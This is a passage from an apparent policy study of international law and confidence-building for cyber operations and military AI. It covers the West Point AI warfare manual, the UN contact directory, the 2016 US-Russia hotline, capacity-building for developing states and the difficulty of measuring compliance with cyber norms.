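A military AI manual modelled on the Tallinn Manual is already under way at the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Schmitt and Sean Watts direct the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. According to the project's web page, *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, drafting began on 15 January 2025 and should run into 2027. *AI Law and Governance*, from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law (NUS CIL), a partner in the project, lists the manual under an alternative title, the West Point Manual, with publication expected in 2028.

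Other partners include the University of Reading, Oxford's school of government, the Netherlands Defence Academy and several US military institutions. They have held workshops on maritime law, cyber operations, state responsibility and operations that involve no attack, as well as a workshop with AI companies. The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and now also covers software that supports human decisions, including the target-recommendation programs that the autonomous weapons group mostly does not address.

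NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026) reports on a meeting in Singapore that April, where Watts explained the manual's method. It follows Tallinn in aiming to state existing law and record a range of reasonable views. Experts draft the text, editors review it, a "red team" attacks its reasoning, and the project plans to consult states later. Participants from Southeast Asia wanted the manual to reflect their region's practice, which they thought would affect its legitimacy. Their concern is reasonable, since the project is based at a US Army academy, which is more closely tied to one country than the centre in Tallinn is.

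Weapons review is a promising subject for such a manual. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. It is unclear when software counts as a new weapon, since an update or further training can change how an approved system behaves. At the Singapore workshop, Anviksha Pachori argued that traditional reviews are insufficient for systems that keep changing after deployment. The manual's experts could propose which changes call for another review, and whether a program that only recommends targets needs one at all. They would also have to consider which rules bind countries that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

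The manual could also clarify the duty to take precautions. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If software produces targets faster than officers can check them, the army may say that a full check was not feasible, even though it chose to work at that speed. Experts could set out when that excuse should be rejected, perhaps by distinguishing an incoming missile from a building that will still be there the next day.

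The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, and few could explain why a trained model flagged a particular vehicle. The manual could describe what they should know about the system instead, such as how it performed in tests and whether the test conditions resembled those where they intend to use it. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko warned the workshop that systems trained on foreign or narrow data may misidentify civilian ships and people in Southeast Asia. He added that many governments there buy AI systems without the means to audit them fully, so a duty to know a system's limits would have little effect unless the seller had to disclose them.

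The manual could at least separate questions about responsibility that people often confuse. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use. Individual guilt is harder to establish. Command responsibility concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a machine is not a subordinate in that sense. Mun-eon Park suggested that a person who foresees unlawful harm and goes ahead anyway may still be liable, though intent becomes harder to prove when the system influences the decision. Drexx Laggui argued that investigators can trace responsibility through the people who bought, tested and deployed a weapon. Experts can explain how far these doctrines reach, but a manual on existing law cannot create a new offence to cover any deaths that fall outside them.

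Huang, the critic of the first Tallinn Manual, made a broader version of this point at a workshop in Singapore. He called for a binding treaty on military AI, arguing that existing law leaves gaps in accountability and does not address the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill. If he is right, a manual that accurately described existing law would leave those gaps in place. Experts also cannot decide what a treaty should cover. Mei Ching Liu told the same workshop that states have argued for more than a decade over whether to define the weapons at issue as "lethal". States also disagree about whether existing law requires human control, with Austria saying it does and the United States saying it does not. The manual's commentary could set out both views, as the Tallinn commentary does for disputes over cyber operations.

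That solution is less useful to engineers than to lawyers. A legal adviser can choose among several reasonable readings when a case comes up, but a developer has to build one of them into the system. Sze Hong Lam examined whether AI could follow treaties directly and concluded that ambiguity and competing interpretations in the law of armed conflict make this very difficult.

### Sea and air manuals as models

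Expert manuals on the law of war date back to at least 1880, when the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, published one on land warfare. It helped shape the regulations attached to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Courts later recognised those regulations as customary law, but only after states had negotiated and adopted the conventions. The precedent therefore supports using a manual as a draft for a treaty as much as using it in place of one.

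The San Remo Manual on naval warfare (1995) shows that a manual can influence armed forces without a treaty. Schmitt notes that the British and Canadian military manuals rely on it heavily, which put its contents into the instructions that officers use. The San Remo Manual lists 57 participants and 95 associated experts and observers, but only about a dozen people formed the core group. Experts produced a similar manual on air and missile warfare in 2010, and Switzerland sponsored training based on it, an idea the Dutch later copied for the Tallinn Manual. Government practitioners, acting in a private capacity, wrote the Newport Manual on naval warfare (2023). Slides from ISMLLW, a society for military law, raise the question of whether such authors produce a better guide than outside "experts".

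Experts on the law of naval warfare could draw on centuries of blockades and captures, and on court decisions about both. Drafters working on military AI have far fewer known cases from which to infer what states regard as lawful, because armed forces disclose little about how they test AI systems or use them in targeting.

Schmitt thinks the Tallinn Manual succeeded mainly because governments urgently wanted answers in 2009 and hardly anyone else was offering them. The AI manual will have more competition. Uncertainty about existing law has already led states to issue their own guiding principles, according to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025). By 2027 or 2028, some governments may have committed to positions that the experts would have preferred to influence.

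A rival manual is also possible. Lawyers working on a manual for military activities in space split into two projects, MILAMOS and Woomera, after some of them, including Schmitt, decided that others were not objective enough. If experts from states that distrust a West Point project wrote their own manual on military AI, each camp's legal advisers could cite a different one.

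## Contact points and other confidence-building measures

Lawyers can classify a cyber incident only once officials know roughly what happened, and in the first hours they often don't. Suppose a port's cargo system stops working. The cause could be a faulty software update, a criminal gang, malware that spread from someone else's conflict, or an attack by a rival state, and at first the port's technicians may not be able to tell which. If ministers already suspect the rival, they may start preparing a response before anyone has ruled out the other explanations.

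In the theory of confidence-building, a phone call can help at this point. The victim asks the suspected government what it knows, and an innocent government has good reason to answer, since it could otherwise face retaliation for something it did not do. False-flag operations, which attackers disguise as another state's work, further increase the risk of blaming the wrong state, according to interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. Côte d'Ivoire told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that without reliable channels a technical incident can become a political crisis.

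### The UN directory, step by step

UN experts first mentioned national contact points for ICT crises in 2013, and the global directory opened on 9 May 2024. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the eleven years in between. Some states, including the United States and China, initially had doubts about the UN's budget and capacity, overlap with regional lists, and sovereignty. The second working group overcame these doubts by agreeing on a basic directory first and adding the details later. Communication checks and exercises had attracted little support as separate proposals, but states accepted them more readily as ways to make the directory work.

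Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Under the draft rules in the United Nations' *Letter from OEWG Chair* (2023), a contact can be an office or a named person, with a telephone number and an email address. A technical contact can check whether a server is sending malicious traffic, while a diplomatic contact can ask other parts of the government what they know. UNODA manages the list of contacts, which participating states can access.

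To use the directory, an official in the affected country looks up the other state's entry and calls or emails the contact. The directory is meant to let governments communicate directly, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, so the UN does not have to pass messages on. Under the 2021 guidance on norm (c), the recipient should acknowledge a notification, but participation is voluntary and each government decides what to share.

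States have not agreed on a standard form for these messages. UNODA circulated an example in March 2025, and that July states agreed only to keep discussing it as a voluntary tool. States including Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia suggested what a template should contain, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* lists contact information, roles and responsibilities, and preferred communication channels among their suggestions. From these fields, the recipient would know who is asking and how to reply. A useful request would also need details such as the affected system, the time of the incident, the addresses the traffic came from and the help the sender wants.

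In the 2025 United Nations report, states said that technical requests should be "factual and objective", which discourages governments from using them to make accusations. They also warned that a rigid form could hinder urgent requests.

Every six months UNODA sends the listed contacts a "ping test", an email asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The first was in June 2024. UNIDIR (2023) had found that a few secretariats running other contact directories did the same, and it recommended asking states regularly for updates because contact details go out of date. A reply shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but not that this person can reach a minister at night or get an answer from an intelligence agency, and a state whose power grid is down may need help much sooner than 24 hours. The exercises are a more demanding test. Over four days in March 2025, contacts practised their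 diplomatic and technical roles in a simulated incident, and states have since asked UNODA to hold such exercises regularly.

By the directory's launch, 92 states had named a contact. In late 2025 a speaker told the First Committee that around 120 had joined, according to a United Nations transcript. That left about 70 UN members outside the directory. Even Tonga, which calls the directory the working group's "flagship practical achievement", said in July 2026 that it was still working to make its own participation complete and current.

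### What Russia and the European Union want from it

Russia and the EU both support the directory, but Russia wants to do more with it. NAMIB reports that at the July 2026 plenary, the Russian delegation stressed the need to improve the directory and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries. In the working group, Russia had also presented technical cooperation, including between emergency response teams, as a way to reinforce measures that states had already agreed. *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, a commentary from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, says that an earlier Russian paper and a rival proposal both suggested that states nominate the contacts they already use in regional networks.

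The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) says the directory is useful when a government does not know whom to call, but should not replace contacts that already work. The EU wants to move the directory into the UN's planned portal for ICT security and is open to further changes based on experience using it.

The difference probably reflects which governments already have channels to each other. EU governments can reach one another and the United States through alliances and networks of response teams, so the directory mainly helps them reach states they know less well or do not trust. Russia has fewer such links with Western governments. But Dominioni names both Russia and the EU among the delegations that objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other states' conduct.

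Other governments worry about being flooded with requests. According to the United Nations transcript of the July 2026 plenary, Australia warned against "overwhelming national points of contact", and the Pacific Islands Forum asked states to use the directory proportionately and with regard for small states' limits. These warnings suggest that some contacts have already received more messages than they can handle, though neither Australia nor the Forum gave an example. Vanuatu said that in a small administration the same few officials may have to run the directory, a 24-hour network under the UN cybercrime convention, links between response teams, and regional arrangements. It asked for clear guidance on which channel to use for which purpose.

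### The eight global measures and the OSCE's sixteen

The directory is the first of eight voluntary global confidence-building measures. Under the other seven, states hold consultations, share strategies and laws, practise confidence-building measures together, exchange information on partnerships and on protecting critical infrastructure, run workshops, and cooperate with companies.

None of the eight measures requires a government to disclose anything about its own cyber forces. During the Cold War, confidence-building measures gave each side some view of the other's military activity, for instance through advance notice of large exercises. A few states proposed similar transparency about cyber capabilities, but the idea won little support. Proposals for mandatory message templates and for a council on attribution, which Ghana had raised, also failed to win wide support. Dominioni concludes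 that states were reluctant to accept measures they saw as intrusive.

The UN list builds on regional practice, including that of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE has 57 members, among them Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Dominioni counts 81 mentions of it in the working group's sessions on confidence-building, more than of any other regional body except the EU. The OSCE adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. These overlap with much of the UN list, including on contact points, consultations and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also include the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities, which some governments tried and failed to add to the UN list as a separate measure.

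The OSCE is a hard test for confidence-building measures because its members include both Russia and states that Russia attacks. According to a podcast from SWP, a German research institute, Russia is continuing its war in Ukraine and targeting fellow members with cyberattacks. The OSCE's sixteen cyber measures have not prevented this, but cooperation has continued. In June 2026 the OSCE held meetings in Vienna on cyber confidence-building with officials from Australia, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and three regional organisations.

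It is less clear how often members use the measures in real incidents. According to interface, an OSCE cyber official and other specialists at a Berlin panel in May 2026 discussed what incentives states need to move from implementing such measures to "actual use". This suggests that use has lagged behind implementation.

### The US–Russian hotline in October 2016

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three channels for ICT incidents. The US Senate Intelligence Committee describes them in its investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election:

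- a link between the two countries' computer emergency response teams, for sharing technical information;
- use of the existing line between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for ICT matters;
- a direct line between senior White House and Kremlin officials for dangerous situations arising from ICT incidents.

The best-documented exchange took place over the line between the nuclear centres, after Washington had warned Moscow by other means. On 7 October 2016, US agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for interfering in the election, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning for Putin. Putin replied about a week later with what Rice described as "denial and obfuscation".

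On 31 October, eight days before the election, the United States sent its message over the hotline. The White House later confirmed the contact, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. In the message, the United States referred to the scanning of state election systems. It also said that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law, according to an official quoted by NBC Philadelphia.

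The Senate committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The United States followed its warning with more technical information. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) quotes an NBC report in which a senior intelligence official called the American message "muddled" and the Russian response non-committal. The post expresses alarm that someone had leaked criticism of an exchange on such a channel.

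None of this shows that the hotline changed what Russia did. If Moscow held back in the last week of the campaign, the hotline message was only one possible reason, because it followed a September meeting between Obama and Putin and the letter of 7 October. The episode is also weak evidence on whether a call can clear up a misunderstanding, since Washington had already decided who was responsible and used the line to deliver a warning. Rice saw a more limited benefit. Russia often complained that the United States did not use official channels for such messages, and using the hotline addressed that complaint without escalating the dispute.

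### Evidence that a channel has helped

There is little public evidence that any of these channels has changed the course of an incident between rival states. Dominioni credits the UN talks with "concrete outcomes" for reducing misunderstanding, but the outcomes listed are the directory, related training and the set of agreed measures, not incidents that went better as a result. Argentina told the Global Mechanism that ping tests alone would not make the directory a success, and that states also needed the confidence to use it when needed.

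Tonga gave the most positive example at the same session, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. After an attack on its health system in 2025, its existing relationships with partners led to rapid help and eventually a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. Tonga called this "what confidence-building measures look like when they work". The case is good evidence that officials who already know each other can organise help faster. But the countries involved were on friendly terms, and Tonga credited established relationships, not the UN directory, so the case provides little evidence about whether a call can calm a dispute between adversaries.

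The lack of evidence is hard to interpret because a successful call might leave no public trace. If two governments privately establish that a criminal gang caused an outage, neither has much reason to announce that they nearly blamed each other.

### Whether the measures are only symbolic

Contact points can seem symbolic because states hide their cyber operations. An official who receives a query may not know what the country's intelligence service is doing, and one who does know will probably deny it. A detailed query can also help the attacker by revealing what the victim has found. A government can cite its place in the directory as proof of good conduct while continuing its operations.

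This criticism is strongest when the suspected state is guilty. When a gang, a third country or stray malware caused the damage, the suspected government wants others to believe its denial, and it can support that denial by sharing logs or shutting down a server. A channel can therefore prevent some mistaken retaliation even if it doesn't stop deliberate attacks. Cuba accepts part of the criticism. It told the Global Mechanism that confidence-building measures alone could not guarantee the peaceful use of ICT and were only a useful tool in the absence of a binding treaty.

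Defenders reply that the measures cost little and keep officials in touch when other relations have broken down. States said in the 2025 report that the working group had itself served as a confidence-building measure because it let them discuss issues on which they disagreed. The OSCE meetings do something similar. Vanuatu's experience shows that the measures can burden a small government, though much of the burden comes from running several channels at once. Still, avoiding one mistake between armed rivals could justify the expense, and the case for contact points rests more on that possibility than on any record of results. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) describes a programme for 2026 and 2027 in which the UN's disarmament advisers are giving the subject fresh attention across international security.

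### Messages about military AI incidents

A contact directory, a crisis line and joint exercises could all carry over to incidents involving military AI, but the contacts would have to include military commands, since a foreign ministry or a computer response team could not quickly explain why a drone had crossed a border. The sender's first message would have to identify the system and describe what it did, when and where. It would also have to state whether anyone had ordered the action, whether a person or the software had made the final choice, whether the system was still active, and what the sender was doing to stop it. The sender would not need to reveal how the software worked. The other side could not easily check a claim of malfunction, so a visible step, such as grounding other drones of the same type, would make the sender more credible. The 24 hours that UNODA allows for a ping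 test would be far too long if more drones were already in the air, so states would have to practise replying within minutes in their exercises.

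## Capacity-building and the participation of the Global South

A government needs trained staff to use a contact directory, an emergency response team to carry out several of the norms, and a lawyer who knows the field to argue about what the law forbids. *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026), a study of the second working group's debates on the subject, reports wide agreement that a state unable to set out its legal position cannot help shape rules that may later bind it. Tonga, Malawi, Mozambique and Laos were among the states that made this point.

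Poorer countries could bargain over capacity-building as well as receive it as aid. The working groups needed every member's consent, and supporters of the norms were asking governments to do things that many could not afford. A government could reply that it would implement the norms once it had the means, a reservation that the 2015 experts had already accepted. Donors had their own interest in helping, since attackers can route an operation through any poorly defended network. Delegates raised capacity-building in 68 to 76 per cent of their statements under each of the other five agenda items. These figures come from a keyword search and include passing mentions.

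The argument about aid extended to sanctions. Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria wanted the working group to reject "unilateral coercive measures", such as blocking internet addresses or removing apps from online stores, which they said kept technology from developing countries. The group's second annual report left that language out.

All UN members agreed in 2021 that aid should follow the recipient's priorities, be politically neutral and come without conditions, but they interpreted these terms differently. Some governments took "without conditions" to rule out political demands by donors. Others also objected to making funding depend on whether recipients carried out the norms. Donors that pay for training to get the norms carried out would find that second reading hard to accept.

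### The fellowship, the portal and the disputed fund

The best-known programme is the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, which pays for women diplomats from small and developing states to join their countries' delegations at UN talks. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsor it, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which coordinates cyber aid, arranges the travel. According to GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*, the current edition has supported more than 120 women from 55 states at the working group and the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention. Fellows also receive training, including four days of teaching by UNIDIR in New York for 40 fellows from 34 states before the working group's last session (UNIDIR, 2025).

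There is some evidence that the programme changed who speaks. It paid for 30 to 35 women to attend a meeting of the first working group in February 2020, and Cyber Policy Portal's *Extending the Women in International Peace and Security in Cyberspace Fellowship Program* credits it with the first gender parity in any First Committee process. GFCE lists no support for the second working group's opening session in December 2021, where women made only 37 per cent of the statements. Fellows attended every later session, and by the last one women made 53 per cent of the statements. Other things changed over those years, including pandemic travel rules, but the fall and recovery in women's participation suggest that the funding helped. The figures do not show whether poorer countries spoke more, because a fellow may speak in place of a male colleague.

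India proposed a cooperation portal in 2022. Supporters wanted a single UN website where a government could look for help without going through a particular donor. Canada, Australia, Samoa and the United States, among others, warned against duplicating existing platforms. The UN secretariat then surveyed existing programmes and found dozens, which supported both sides' arguments. A small ministry would benefit from a single guide to so many programmes, but some existing platforms already offered one.

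States agreed in 2024 to build the UN portal for ICT security capacity-building in stages, starting with a website for the permanent forum. CADE's *India to fund UN portal to strengthen global ICT security capacity-building* (2026) reports that India offered on 24 July 2026 to pay the full cost of setting up and running the portal. The plan includes a library, a calendar, a discussion forum and a catalogue of training matched to countries' needs. India's national emergency response team will advise on development, testing and infrastructure. The offer covers the cost, but it makes the portal dependent on a single donor, even though the portal is meant to free recipients from dependence on donors. UN management of the site should limit that risk.

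Gafoor, the working group's chair, convened a Global Roundtable in New York on 10 May 2024, with participants from more than 50 states. UNIDIR's *Accelerating ICT Security Capacity Building* (2024) describes it as the first UN event devoted entirely to cyber capacity-building. Makumane and Martynova say that the meeting drew attention to the issue but was too short to match many offers with needs. States have since agreed to hold such meetings regularly.

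States argued most about a voluntary fund, which would pay for officials to attend UN meetings and for projects in their countries. The UN Secretariat's *Initial report outlining the proposal for the development and operationalization* (2025) sketched two versions:

| Annual budget | Delegates sponsored, twice a year | Capacity-building activities |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| $5 million | 20 | Up to 10, some possibly lasting several years |

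The African Group, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Kiribati and Uruguay supported the fund. The United States, the European Union, Canada and France pointed to the UN's shortage of money or the overlap with existing schemes such as the fellowship. Vanuatu did too, so small states were divided. Nigeria, Argentina and Mexico welcomed private donations, while Russia and Nicaragua feared that companies, and the governments behind them, would put pressure on recipients.

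These sums are small compared with the €140 million that the EU alone has committed to cyber capacity-building projects around the world, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The dispute is better explained as one about who controls the spending. Under the secretariat's plan, donors could not reserve their money for particular activities, and a body of donor and recipient states would advise on which projects to choose, whereas a government that gives aid directly can make those decisions itself.

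The 2025 final report left the fund to be worked out later. At the Global Mechanism's first meeting, in March 2026, many delegations, mostly from developing countries, asked for the fund to be made a priority, Digital Watch reported. The thematic group on capacity-building is now responsible for the fund, the portal and the roundtable. Fifteen delegations, with Argentina speaking for them, first proposed the group.

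### Who speaks and who makes proposals

Even the largest cyber expert groups included only about one UN member in eight, and because they met in private, outsiders cannot tell who spoke or whose wording was adopted. Participation in the working groups is much better documented. Dominioni and Persi Paoli find that the number of states speaking in the second group rose moderately from the 77 that spoke at its first session. African states account for much of the increase, with twice as many speaking in some cases as in earlier sessions. The number of Latin American and Western speakers fell slightly towards the end.

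EU Cyber Direct's *How African States Can Promote the Common African Position* puts African states at about 30 per cent of speakers in the substantive sessions, which would roughly match their share of UN membership. Counts by Dominioni and Persi Paoli suggest a lower figure, particularly in the early sessions.

A minority of delegations did much of the talking about capacity-building. Thirty-two spoke ten times or more, led by Russia with 20 interventions and the EU, the Netherlands, Iran and France with 19 each. More than half of the 32 were developing countries, but only three were African: Egypt, South Africa and Ghana. Chad, Ethiopia, Mali and Sierra Leone each spoke once. These counts somewhat understate African participation, because Nigeria also spoke for the whole African Group.

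Developing countries also made several of the more concrete proposals, and they had more influence over the services the UN might offer than over the rules. The Philippines suggested a catalogue of training based on countries' needs, and Kuwait proposed a digital tool for tracking how a government carries out the norms. Both ideas reached the final report, as did India's portal and the thematic group, though some appeared only as subjects for more discussion. Requests that would have limited what other governments could do were less successful. States accepted neither the ban on coercive measures nor the thematic group on international law that several African delegations wanted.

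### How the African Union wrote its common position

The African Union's common position on international law in cyberspace, adopted in January 2024, is the clearest case of training that contributed to a legal text. The union sent its members a questionnaire on subjects including sovereignty, espionage and attribution. Only two of the 55 replied, according to *Taking Stock of Africa's Continental Cyber Security Architecture* (Assefa, 2024), a presentation by one of the union's legal officers.

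*The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, published on EJIL: Talk!, gives the drafting lawyer's account of the process. It explains that the project put training first because many governments outside the West have few lawyers or technical experts with time for the subject.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | First training course, online |
| May 2023 | The union's Commission on International Law adopts a first draft |
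| June 2023 | Second course, in Addis Ababa; a revised draft goes to member states |
| July 2023 | Third course, in New York, for African delegates to the UN |
| August 2023 | The union's Peace and Security Council sets up a working group open to all members |
| November–December 2023 | The working group meets in Tunisia and agrees on almost the whole text |
| January 2024 | Members settle the remaining paragraphs, and the Council adopts the position unanimously |

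More than 200 people attended the courses, which Canada's foreign ministry paid for and helped to organise. The trainers included Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who worked on the Tallinn Manual, and Dapo Akande of the Oxford Process. The organisers invited African professors to question what the trainers said. Amani Africa's *Consideration of the Draft Common African Position* describes the three events as consultations as well as training, and member states discussed early drafts in closed sessions on the last day of the Addis Ababa and New York events.

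Germany and the United Kingdom helped pay for the meeting in Tunisia. Delegations included diplomats, engineers, and military and intelligence officers. Moroccan specialists explained the kinds of intrusion that African states might face. Forensic experts from Cameroon and Tanzania explained the difference between technically tracing an attack and holding a state legally responsible for it, and why some governments would struggle to stop attacks launched from their territory. As a result, the text puts more weight on international cooperation.

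The commission adopted the first draft before two of the three training courses had taken place, so the courses cannot explain most of its content. They more plausibly helped governments that had ignored a questionnaire to judge a draft, ask for changes and defend the result.

Foreign influence was possible at several points. Assefa's presentation lists an exchange of views with Britain and Germany among the working group's tasks. African governments took British money and Tallinn training, but on sovereignty, one of the most disputed questions in the field, they adopted a stricter position than either Britain or the Tallinn experts.

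Other regions may find the method harder to copy. The drafter acknowledges that African states' interests were broadly aligned, since few of them conduct hostile cyber operations. A region that includes both frequent attackers and their targets would have more disagreements to resolve. Through the position, 55 states backed the sovereignty rule at once, though that did not settle the matter at the UN.

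### Dependence on donors, influence and small delegations

China, Venezuela and Nicaragua told the working group that aid can create a dependence that donors exploit. The fellowship is clearly open to this criticism because its seven sponsors are Western governments or their close allies. These sponsors generally prefer carrying out the existing norms to negotiating a treaty, and fellows may learn the subject from that point of view.

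But South Africa, which has kept its distance from both camps, called the fellowship "essential", according to a United Nations transcript. Some countries that receive training now also provide it. Thailand, which says it has benefited from courses on international law, hosts a centre, run with Japan, that trains officials from across Southeast Asia. India says it has offered nearly 50,000 fully funded training places to people from developing countries in five years, though these cover subjects as varied as e-government and data analysis.

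Critics also complain that delegates attend without influencing anything. EU Cyber Direct argues that participation without the skills to contribute is a formality that lends legitimacy to other people's decisions. Katherine Getao of DiploFoundation is more favourable in Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*, crediting the second working group with broad and inclusive participation. The two views are compatible. More governments took part, and some of their proposals succeeded, but few of those proposals limited powerful states.

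Small delegations face a more practical problem, because the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups meet in the same week. EU Cyber Direct says a delegation without enough staff to cover both, or without interpretation into its working language, has been "formally included and practically excluded". Samuel (2025), in *UN Cyber OEWG Ends After Five-Year Run*, expects the option of attending online to increase participation. Attending online will save on air fares, but it won't provide more staff. Time zones are also a problem, since a meeting that opens at 10 a.m. in New York starts at 3 a.m. in Kiribati's capital. Even the larger version of the voluntary fund would bring only 20 delegates to each meeting.

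Outside experts could make up for some of the shortage. But EU Cyber Direct reports that objecting states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations in the forum's first round of applications. It also expects most of the expertise that is admitted to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America.

### Regional talks on military AI

The organisers of the REAIM summits have tried to involve more governments through regional meetings. They held five consultations before the 2024 summit. They held another five in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, ahead of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises the 2025 round for UNIDIR, which facilitated the consultations. South Korea and Spain, both summit hosts, funded the study.

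Participants in different regions shared several worries, including that armed groups would acquire AI and that its use could escalate a conflict. They wanted help turning general principles into procedures, such as those for buying systems and reviewing whether they are lawful. They also said unequal access to expertise, data and infrastructure affects both how governments see the risks and what they can do about them.

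Priorities differed by region. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered police work, border security and organised crime because of the region's security problems. A text limited to the conduct of armed forces would leave out much of what those governments care about.

Many states said during the consultations that they would rather negotiate at the UN than in initiatives outside it. The first UN exchanges devoted to military AI took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, according to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The week before, UNIDIR (2026) had brought 33 women diplomats, representing 32 countries and one regional organisation, to the city for its Women in AI Fellowship, which resembles the cyber programme.

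On the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) says the centre will combine research, dialogue and practical help, including guidance for governments writing national AI and defence strategies. The centre also plans a lexicon of AI security terms, which could save small delegations time when a dispute is about vocabulary. It is too new to have results to judge.

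Nairobi is due to host the next REAIM summit, the first in Africa, in April 2027. Kenya co-hosted the 2025 African consultation, so it knows what other governments in the region want from the summit.

States without military AI may have less at stake than they had in the cyber talks. A country can suffer a cyberattack without having a cyber force of its own. Costa Rica, Malawi and Vanuatu all told the working group about attacks on their own institutions. Military AI does most of its direct harm where armed forces are fighting, so a peaceful island state may see it as a distant problem. The danger is closer, and potentially deadly, for a country with an insurgency or a hostile neighbour.

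Many governments that cannot build military AI systems will still buy them. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on remarks at the June exchanges, warns that buying the technology can also create dependence. The brief suggests questions to ask before signing a contract and recommends considering whether the buyer can audit a system and retire it securely. This work calls for procurement lawyers and test engineers, whom a cyber emergency response team would not normally employ.

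Poorer countries may also have less to bargain with on military AI than on cyber security. Wealthy states gain some protection when they help another country secure its networks, because attackers then find those networks harder to use. They gain less from training officials in a country that has no military AI. Governments seeking such training may have to bargain with their votes in the General Assembly or their value as customers.

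## How well states have kept the norms

Supporters of the norms, contact points and training programmes hoped these would make harmful cyber operations rarer. It is hard to tell whether they have, because governments keep most operations secret, victims often stay silent, and an attack that a government decides against leaves no evidence.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

The full extent of even a well-publicised attack can take months to become public. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked wind farms, solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland. In February 2026, Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) described the attack as thwarted in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*. In August, CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, disclosed in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at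 a second plant.

Totals also depend heavily on what researchers count. Rottinger and colleagues use the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which is led by Heidelberg University. It recorded 179 operations against targets in the EU in 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency counted 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). About 80 per cent of the attacks in the agency's figures were ideologically driven, and 7 per cent were espionage.

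EuRepoC is much more selective. Under the rules in its *Data collection and processing*, an incident must be publicly reported and must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. It must also have a political dimension, such as a government victim or a suspected state attacker. The project's researchers explained in Lawfare that they could not include every one of the millions of attacks each year that flood websites with traffic.

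Until early 2023, EuRepoC recorded attacks on critical infrastructure only if they met a political condition. It then began recording all such attacks that became public, including purely criminal ones. It recorded 63 operations in April 2023, compared with a monthly average of 48. According to EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024), the wider criteria were the main reason for the increase since February. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, still gave them as part of the explanation for the higher numbers since then. A graph that runs through 2023 therefore exaggerates the growth in attacks.

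The figures for 2024 and 2025 both follow the wider rules, so they are easier to compare:

| Recorded by EuRepoC | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations against targets in the EU | 211 | 179 |
| Targets affected in the EU | 357 | 388 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure in the EU | 115 | 87 |
| Operations against targets outside the EU | 583 | 480 |

The number of operations fell, but each tended to reach more victims, partly because attackers broke into companies that supply software to many others. Russian operations also became more disruptive. Rottinger and colleagues found a disruptive element in over 69 per cent of the operations they attribute to Russian groups, up from 55 per cent.

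EuRepoC's quarterly briefings count operations when researchers add them to the database, so they do not match the annual figures. Bund and colleagues reported 224 additions in the third quarter of 2025. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) reported 162 in the second quarter of 2026, 9 per cent below the long-term average.

This decline is not good evidence of better compliance. The database includes espionage, which the norms do not mention, and crime, for which a state may bear no responsibility, and it misses incidents that stay confidential. Holyrood reported that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said his agency had dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them believed to be linked to hostile states. That is more than twice the number EuRepoC recorded for the whole EU in 2025, although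 the two may use different thresholds for an incident.

Public reporting is probably also skewed by nationality. Western security companies and governments publish much of what outsiders know about cyber operations, and they have more reason to expose Russian, Chinese and Iranian hackers than American or Israeli ones.

### Six operations tested against norm (f)

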